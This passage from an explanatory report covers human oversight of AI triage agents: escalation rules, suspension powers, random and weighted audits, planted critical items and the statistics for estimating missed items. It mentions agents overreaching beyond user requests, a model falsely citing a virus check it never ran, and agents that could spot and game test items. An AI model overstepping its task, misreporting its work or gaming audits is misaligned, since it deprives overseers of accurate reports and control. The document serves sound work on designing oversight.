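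The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and wrote plausible explanations for them. When a reversed verdict called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw it missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working without the agent. Verdicts that wrongly called an email malicious had no clear effect. Seeing the agent's wrong verdicts therefore made analysts more likely to miss malicious emails, which is the most serious error in triage.

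Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that having people read emails the agent classifies as harmless has little benefit. That seems too strong. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails, the rate the experiment was designed to imitate. Analysts who read only the flagged emails would correctly identify about 70 malicious ones. If they also read the unflagged emails, they would find about 11 of the remaining 20, bringing the total to 81, roughly what analysts managed without the agent.

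Those extra reviews are expensive, but they catch some malicious emails. One in 20 of the emails marked harmless was malicious, and analysts caught 54 per cent of these, so they would read about 37 emails for each malicious one they found. At $50 a review, the reviews are worth doing if a missed malicious email costs more than $1,850. A more accurate agent would raise the cost of finding each one, and reviewers who saw fewer errors might also become less careful.

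Standing rules don't necessarily stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately let about 40 per cent of these through, while people who first wrote rules for types of action let through about 60 per cent. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but they usually said yes when the agent asked. Errands differ from triage, but in both, a rule that refers a decision to a person works only if that person decides well.

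In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the general public. Training or the academy's selection of students might explain the gap.

Changes to the interface can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations sometimes made over-reliance worse, but they reduced it when checking the system's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. In triage, a link to the log line that supports a verdict should therefore be more useful than a fluent paragraph explaining it.

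Hiding the agent's verdict until analysts have recorded their own judgement may not reduce the agent's benefit much either. In Bono's trial, analysts who read only the flagged emails found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as analysts without the agent. About 83 per cent of that gain came from the shorter queue rather than from the verdicts and explanations.

Software developers have similar trouble with permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that practitioners clicked through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure, and recommends showing whether an action can be undone. That label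 could mislead in triage, because anyone can reopen a closed alert but people usually have no reason to look at it again.

Over months, people may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues from research on automation that supervising a capable system weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It recommends deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers, and practice that preserves expertise. A triage team could have each analyst investigate a few items a week without the agent.

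### Rules for escalation

Suppose a software company receives 1,000 items a day and its reviewers can read 130 carefully. The following rules let the agent close most items but send people the ones where an unnoticed error would be worst. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so an attacker who manipulates the agent can't change them.

**Some classes never close automatically.** A person must decide any item that:

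- claims that somebody is exploiting a flaw or has obtained personal data;
- suggests a danger to life or health;
- involves administrator accounts, security logs or the systems that publish the company's software;
- concerns an AI system acting outside its task;
- comes back after somebody objects to its closure;
- comes from a product, log or detection rule that the agent has not handled before.

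A keyword filter and the agent both check for these classes, and a match from either is enough. The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's.

**Closing an item requires stronger evidence than escalating it.** One concrete sign of harm is enough to escalate. To close an item, the agent must give a specific harmless explanation and cite a supporting record that the sender could not have written. If it cannot do both after five searches, the item goes to a person.

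**An empty or failed search counts as unknown.** When a search finds nothing, the software checks the same log and period for an event that must be there, such as a routine hourly message. If that event is also missing, the software marks the search as failed. Neither an empty search nor a failed one can justify closing a case.

**An item can change teams twice.** If it needs a third transfer, the duty manager chooses a team that day. That team keeps the item until somebody resolves it, though it can ask others for help.

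**Timers escalate items but never close them.** Each timer starts when the item arrives, and comments, transfers and new labels don't reset it. The limit is 30 minutes for a possible attack in progress, 18 hours for an item with a reporting deadline, and five working days for anything else that needs a person. If nobody has opened the item by then, the system pages a deputy and then the duty manager.

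**One named person, not a team, owns each escalated item.** One executive also owns the agent's permissions and signs any change to them.

Reports about the agent go to a separate address, which the agent cannot read or write to. Someone outside the team that runs the agent reads these reports every day.

**One person on each shift can suspend the agent.** That person doesn't need permission to stop it from closing items, but the executive must approve a restart in writing. The agent can keep ranking items while suspended. Reasons to suspend it include a confirmed miss, an unannounced change of model and an unexplained jump in closures.

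The workloads below are invented for this example. A company can measure its own by running the agent for a few weeks without letting it close anything.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that never close | A wrong verdict hides the most harmful items | 40 reviews |
| Stronger evidence to close | The agent accepts a thin or false explanation | 50 reviews |
| Unknown searches | The agent mistakes a bad search for safety | 20 reviews and extra computing |
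| Limit on transfers | Teams keep passing an item around | Half an hour for the duty manager |
| Timers | An open item waits unread | About five pages, some at night |
| Named owner | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it | A rota that covers nights and holidays |
| Separate route | The agent closes a report about itself, or nobody reads one, as at Cline | About 20 minutes, partly for people trying to jump the queue |
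| Power to suspend | Staff don't know who can stop a faulty system | None normally; up to 880 unclosed items while suspended |

The agent also escalates about ten items with concrete signs of harm, which brings the total to 120 reviews. If more than 130 items need a person, the surplus stays open in ranked order, because reviewers would catch fewer critical items if they read everything faster. A surplus that lasts for weeks means the company needs more reviewers or fewer false alarms from its detection rules.

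The extra review work created by the evidence rule is the hardest to estimate in advance. The test of AIDA by Tsegai and colleagues helps little, because attacks made up nearly a fifth of its alerts, a larger share than in an ordinary queue. In an ordinary queue, most of the extra reviews would be of harmless items that nobody had documented.

### One alert from start to finish

At 02:14 on a Saturday, a company's monitoring system detects its nightly backup account sending 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an unfamiliar address. A thief using that account would produce much the same traffic as a backup.

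1. The alert matches none of the classes that a person must decide. It suggests a possible attack in progress, so a 30-minute timer starts.
2. The agent finds a change record saying that the backups will move to a new storage company next Friday. The date is wrong, so the record can't support a closure.
3. The agent searches for earlier transfers to the address and finds none. The software then looks for the previous night's backup in the same log, finds nothing and marks the search as failed.
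4. After five searches, the agent has no adequate explanation and no concrete sign of theft. It pauses the transfer, which is easy to restart, and sends the alert to the on-call analyst by name.
5. The analyst is busy with another incident. At 02:44 the system pages her deputy, who reads the evidence without the agent's opinion. He records that he suspects theft and asks the storage team.
6. The storage team doesn't recognise the address and passes the alert to the network team, which tries to send it back. As this would be the third transfer, it goes to the duty manager instead.
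7. She phones the head of storage, who explains that his team moved the backups a week early and forgot to update the record. The deputy confirms the address with the storage company, restarts the transfer and closes the alert.
8. He also notices that the agent had searched the log in the wrong time zone, and reports this through the separate route. The person on shift with the power to suspend the agent stops it from closing alerts that depend on that log until engineers have fixed the search.

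The alert was harmless and took perhaps two hours of people's time. If that costs $400 and a theft would cost $500,000, the effort is worthwhile as long as at least one such alert in 1,250 is a theft. The company also learned that its agent had been searching the wrong hours, which may have led it to close other alerts wrongly.

### How official guidance compares

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ranks vulnerabilities with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. An analyst assesses whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how it would affect the organisation's mission and the public. The assessment leads to one of four decisions. "Track" leaves the flaw to the normal update cycle and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" brings in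 supervisors, and "Act" brings in senior leaders as well.

This suits a triage agent because a person can check four short answers with evidence attached more easily than a long rationale. But SSVC assumes the flaw is real, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to close a report as invalid. The lowest answer on exploitation also means there is no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration of an attack, and an agent that searched badly would choose it. The company would need to add "unknown" as an answer and send those cases to a person.

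Rules on human oversight are less specific. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret results, and override or reverse them. They object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this for each decision. The furniture shop's reviewer, described earlier, could override any of the 200 closures he reviewed but had only six seconds for each. A useful rule would also limit how many items a reviewer receives.

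The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests reducing over-reliance by giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance. That is worth doing but probably not enough. Bono told analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct 95 per cent of the time, but they still missed nearly half of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a shift towards giving reviewers more options than approving or rejecting an action. Amazon's agent service, for example, can return control to a person, who can change the proposed action or add missing facts. In triage, a reviewer who doubts an agent's decision to close a case could order one more search instead of having to accept the decision or open a full investigation.

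Public health and finance offer more precise models for deciding what must go to a person. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases there are. The same principle applies to the classes of report that an agent may never close. They also note that the EU's DORA rules make financial firms combine incidents with the same root cause before judging their severity, while California's SB 53 has no such provision. The software company should likewise combine related complaints before judging their severity.

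## Finding wrongly closed items afterwards

Under the rules above, the agent still closes about 880 of the software company's 1,000 daily items, and some of those closures will be wrong. The company has to search for wrongly closed items because, unlike false escalations, they don't prompt people to complain.

Without that search, the numbers on a dashboard can improve while the agent gets worse. Suppose a team receives 10,000 items each month, 20 of them critical, and loosens its agent's settings at the end of March.

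| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Items the agent closed | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False escalations | 982 | 190 |
| Share of escalations that were critical | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Critical items missed | 2 | 10 |

The team can easily count the figures in the first three rows, and they make the change look like a success. It doesn't know the miss rate in the last row, which has risen from 10 to 50 per cent.

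Accuracy figures can also improve because people defer to the agent, as noted earlier for Elastic's vulnerability reports. Elastic reports in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that its agents' verdicts on security alerts now match the analysts' closing reasons 92 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. A good part of the gain is probably real, because the company gave the agents much more context, such as instructions for each detection rule and the outcomes of the past 30 days' cases. But some of it may come from deference. When the match rate was 60 per cent, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries and were making up their own minds, whereas now they read the summary first.

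Elastic has since added a button that lets an analyst close a case and record that the AI was correct in one click. The agents treat the analyst's choice as correct when they review past cases, so a careless click can influence their verdicts on similar alerts for the next month.

Elastic's Maggie Musquez, who works on the system, has also explained why the team lets AI close 12 per cent of cases on its own, and has published the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence. HackerOne offers less, since Lee gives figures for speed and volume but no miss rate. But Elastic's accuracy figures combine misses with false alarms, so they can't replace searching the closed items for misses.

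### Random audits

The simplest search is to pick closed items at random and have people investigate them again. Suppose they check 300 and find no misses. If a share *r* of all closures is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest *r* that still gives a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows how to calculate the exact upper limit on the rate of a side effect when no patient in a medical trial suffers it. An approximation called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size, works well for samples larger than about 30. If reviewers check 300 closures and find no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 1 per cent, so 10,000 closures could still include about 100 wrongly closed items.

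The share of closures that are wrong also differs from the miss rate. Suppose people found 18 critical items among the month's escalations. If the closures contained 100 more, the agent would have missed 85 per cent of all critical items, and the audit could still have found none of the 100.

A limit of 1 wrong closure in 10,000 requires the 30,000 clean checks mentioned earlier, which would cost $1.5 million at $50 each. A team that checks 40 closures a day would need about two years, and the agent will probably have changed long before then.

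Small samples with no misses are therefore easy to overrate. For example, the model in Canale's complete system dismissed none of 25 attacks, but its true miss rate could have been as high as 11 per cent.

The rule also assumes that auditors recognise a miss when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If auditors recognise 85 per cent of critical items, the lower end of the human baseline in *SIR-Bench*, the upper limit after 300 checks that find no misses rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent. If they recognise only 54 per cent, like the analysts in Bono's trial who saw the agent's wrong verdicts, it rises to 1.9 per cent.

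Auditors should not see the agent's verdict, or even know that the agent closed the item. The organisation can hide this by mixing closed items with escalated ones. Software that the agent can't influence should choose which items to audit, and the audit should happen before the organisation deletes the logs that an investigator would need.

### Checking risky closures more often

An average can hide a category that the agent handles badly, as Elastic found when it moved from 300 reports to its full history. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 99.3 per cent of AIDA's closures were right, and that average hid a network scan that AIDA had missed.

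A team can check a larger share of the closures it thinks are more likely to be wrong. If 1,000 of a month's 10,000 closures rest on a single supporting record and the other 9,000 have more evidence, the team might check 200 of the first group and 100 of the second.

The team finds four misses, all in the first group. Each item checked in that group represents five closures (1,000 ÷ 200), and each item checked in the second group represents 90. The estimate is therefore 4 × 5 + 0 × 90 = 20 misses. Without these weights, four misses in 300 checks would suggest about 133, an overestimate, because the team deliberately checked more heavily where misses were common.

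If there were 20 misses, all in the first group, an even sample of 300 would have had a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 99 per cent for the uneven sample.

The disadvantage is that the team learns less about the larger group. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If the team checks 100 of 9,000 closures and finds no misses, there could still be up to about 270 in the group. If it had found one, its estimate would have risen from 20 to 110. The team should report both the estimate and the upper limit for each group, and it should keep checking categories that seem safe.

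### Planting known critical items

Random audits are inefficient when critical items are rare, because nearly everything the auditors read is harmless. The organisation can instead insert items it knows are critical and count how many survive triage. If the agent handles all 100 inserted items correctly, the upper limit on its miss rate for items of that kind is about 3 per cent, compared with 85 per cent after the clean audit of 300 closures.

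Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes a test of this sort for choosing a model. The testers plant a realistic intrusion in a working installation of Elastic's software and give every model the same tasks. They record each tool the model calls and the settings it uses, then judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The record matters because a model can declare a malicious program clean by citing a virus check it never ran. Elastic publishes the results and keeps updating them.

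Testing models doesn't cover the rest of a company's triage process, so a company should also send planted items through its own queue. Suppose it plants 60. The agent escalates 54, the right team receives 50 of those, and people recognise 43 in time. The agent missed 10 per cent, but the whole process failed on 28 per cent. With only 60 items, the agent's true miss rate could plausibly be about 4 to 20 per cent.

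The team also has to decide in advance how to count unfinished cases. *HESP* (2026), a study of alert-triage agents that run on local models, fixed its measures before each experiment. It reports how often the agent named a harmless cause for a real attack, how often it did the reverse, how often it named the wrong cause, and how often it reached no verified verdict. The first of these, the missed-attack rate, covers only cases that ended with a verdict. An agent that times out on every difficult attack could therefore have a low missed-attack rate, and only the share of unresolved cases would reveal the problem.

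Planted items have to look real. If they all come from the same test account or arrive at 10:00 on a Tuesday, the agent may respond to that pattern instead of the danger. Canale tested whether irrelevant details gave away the simulated attacks, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Identifiers such as account names scored 0.50, the format of the records 0.61, and their timing 0.63. The content scored 0.72. A company can run the same check on its planted items.

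A test that plants critical items should also plant harmless lookalikes, such as an approved transfer that resembles a theft. Otherwise an agent could pass by escalating anything that looks like a test. Some of the critical items should be of kinds that nobody used to tune the agent, since a test built only from past incidents will mostly measure whether the agent remembers them.

Planted test items can leak into what the agent learns from. Elastic's agent, for example, reads the past month's closed cases. If those include a planted theft with the note "closed: test", the agent may treat this pattern as harmless and could then close a real theft. The company should keep planted items out of the case history and any training data, and stop using an item once its details have spread.

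Responders may also act on a planted item, for example by shutting down a server that customers depend on or telling a regulator about a breach that never happened. Safer tests use decoy accounts and machines, and someone outside the triage team keeps a list of the planted items. Responders check with that person before taking a step that would be hard to undo.

That check must be quick, and staff must never wait because they think an item is probably a test. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue partly because they mistook a real warning for part of a hacking test. Planting test items too often could teach a team to make the same mistake, so a few items a week, at irregular times, are probably better than a large batch.

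### Two reviews of the same closures

If two people separately review the same closures, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 misses, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that she finds about half of what is there. Her 15 should then be about half the total:

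estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different misses, so about five remain unseen.

The estimate is correct on average only if one reviewer finding an item doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. In practice, some misses are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 40 misses and each reviewer finds 20. If their findings were independent, about 10 misses would be on both lists and the estimate would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. But if both mostly find the same easy ones, 16 might be on both lists, and the estimate would be 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. The reviewers have found 24 between them, so they would conclude that only one is left, when there are 16.

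Two AI reviewers are especially likely to share blind spots because, as described earlier, their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between people's forecasting errors, far below its figures for models from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that the overlap in errors is larger still for models from the same developer. These findings are a good reason to pair a model with a person, preferably an analyst who uses different logs.

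Having the agent reread its own closures is an even weaker check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, but corrected errors more readily when they came from another source. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent across the models tested, which are now old. A model used for auditing should at least start afresh, be shown the closure as somebody else's work, and run its own searches.

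The method also requires a lot of reading. The estimate is rough unless both reviewers find at least about ten of the same wrongly closed items. If 1 closure in 500 is wrong, each reviewer would have to read about 15,000 closures to encounter 30 wrong ones. Two full reviews therefore make most sense for a small, risky category or a set of planted items. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, unless the reviewers' specialities differ so much that each tends to find what the other overlooks, in which case it may be too high.

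### Appeals and later incidents

Reporters' objections reveal some wrong closures without an audit. Lee says that researchers who disagreed with HackerOne's decisions have been among the biggest drivers of its accuracy improvements. Objections take little effort to collect, and they often include facts the agent lacked.

As with the Next.js issues, objections give only a minimum for how often the agent is wrong. If people object to 40 of 2,000 closures and reviewers uphold 10 of the objections, at least 0.5 per cent of the closures were wrong. Drug regulators face the same problem because patients and doctors choose whether to report side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance tells companies not to use the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is.

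A company can survey a random sample of customers whose complaints the agent closed and ask whether their problems have gone away. Security alerts have no reporter to ask, so the nearest equivalent is to search the closed alerts after each intrusion for the accounts, machines and addresses involved. Investigators can then establish whether the agent or a person closed a warning, or whether there was no alert. Similarly, when engineers fix a serious bug, they can search the closed tickets for earlier reports of it.

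Finding wrongly closed items requires keeping records for a long time. Half of the espionage cases in the Mandiant figures given earlier went undetected for more than 122 days. In most such cases, a company that deletes closed alerts after 90 days would have lost the earliest ones by the time it discovered the intrusion.

Tracing also misses intrusions that nobody has discovered and critical items that happened to cause no harm. Once investigators know about an incident, an ambiguous alert can look like an obvious warning. To judge whether closing it was unreasonable, they can mix it with other alerts from the same day and give them all to analysts who don't know about the incident.

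### When an old audit stops counting

An audit's results apply only to the version of the agent that closed the items. If the vendor replaces the model, 300 clean checks of the old version and 300 of the new one can't be counted as 600 checks of one agent. The same is true after a new prompt or a new source of evidence. Elastic says it raised agreement from 60 to 92 per cent without changing the model, and a bad change could presumably lower accuracy by as much.

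An agent that reads recent cases can start to behave differently without anyone editing it, so an audit from the spring is weak evidence of how it behaves in the autumn. The team therefore needs to keep sampling the items it closes.

Reorganisations can also make evidence out of date. If the display team hands the code for window size to a new editor team, old evidence about routing no longer applies, and the correct answers for the planted items need updating. Evidence about closures may still hold if the agent closes items in the same way as before.

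Before a new version is allowed to close anything, the team can run it alongside the old one on the same items and on a set of planted ones. If the versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 items, people can read all 100 and see which version was right more often. This finds new mistakes with little reading, but it doesn't reveal those that both versions make, so the random audit has to start again as well.

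### What to report and when to withdraw authority

A manager needs only a few figures each month.

| Figure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at each severity, with its upper limit | Planted items and a weighted random audit | The planted items are too easy |
| Time from arrival until a person reads the item | Time stamps, giving the slowest tenth as well as the median | The team leaves out items that nobody read |
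| Handoffs per item | Count every change of team | Teams close an item and open a new one instead of transferring it |
| Reopen rate, and the share of objections upheld | Reopened items divided by closures | The company makes it harder to object |

The severity in the first row has to come from the auditors or from whoever planted the item. If the team used the agent's own labels, a critical item the agent had marked as minor would count as minor, and the miss rate for critical items would look far too low.

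The company should decide before it sees the figures which result will end the agent's authority to close items. If an agent met the earlier limit of 1 wrong closure in 10,000, there would be only a 3 per cent chance of finding even one miss in 300 random checks. A single critical miss in those checks is therefore strong evidence that the agent isn't safe enough, though 300 clean checks can't show that it is. After such a miss, the company should withdraw the agent's authority over that class of items until the team has found the cause, searched for similar closures and tested the agent again.

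The test can be looser where misses cost less. If a miss costs $5,000 and a review costs $50, the limit is 1 in 100, and an agent exactly at the limit would average three misses in 300 checks. It would have seven or more misses only about 3 per cent of the time, so seven would be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing its authority.

The authority should also lapse if the team skips an audit. Otherwise, a month in which nobody looked for misses would count in the agent's favour.
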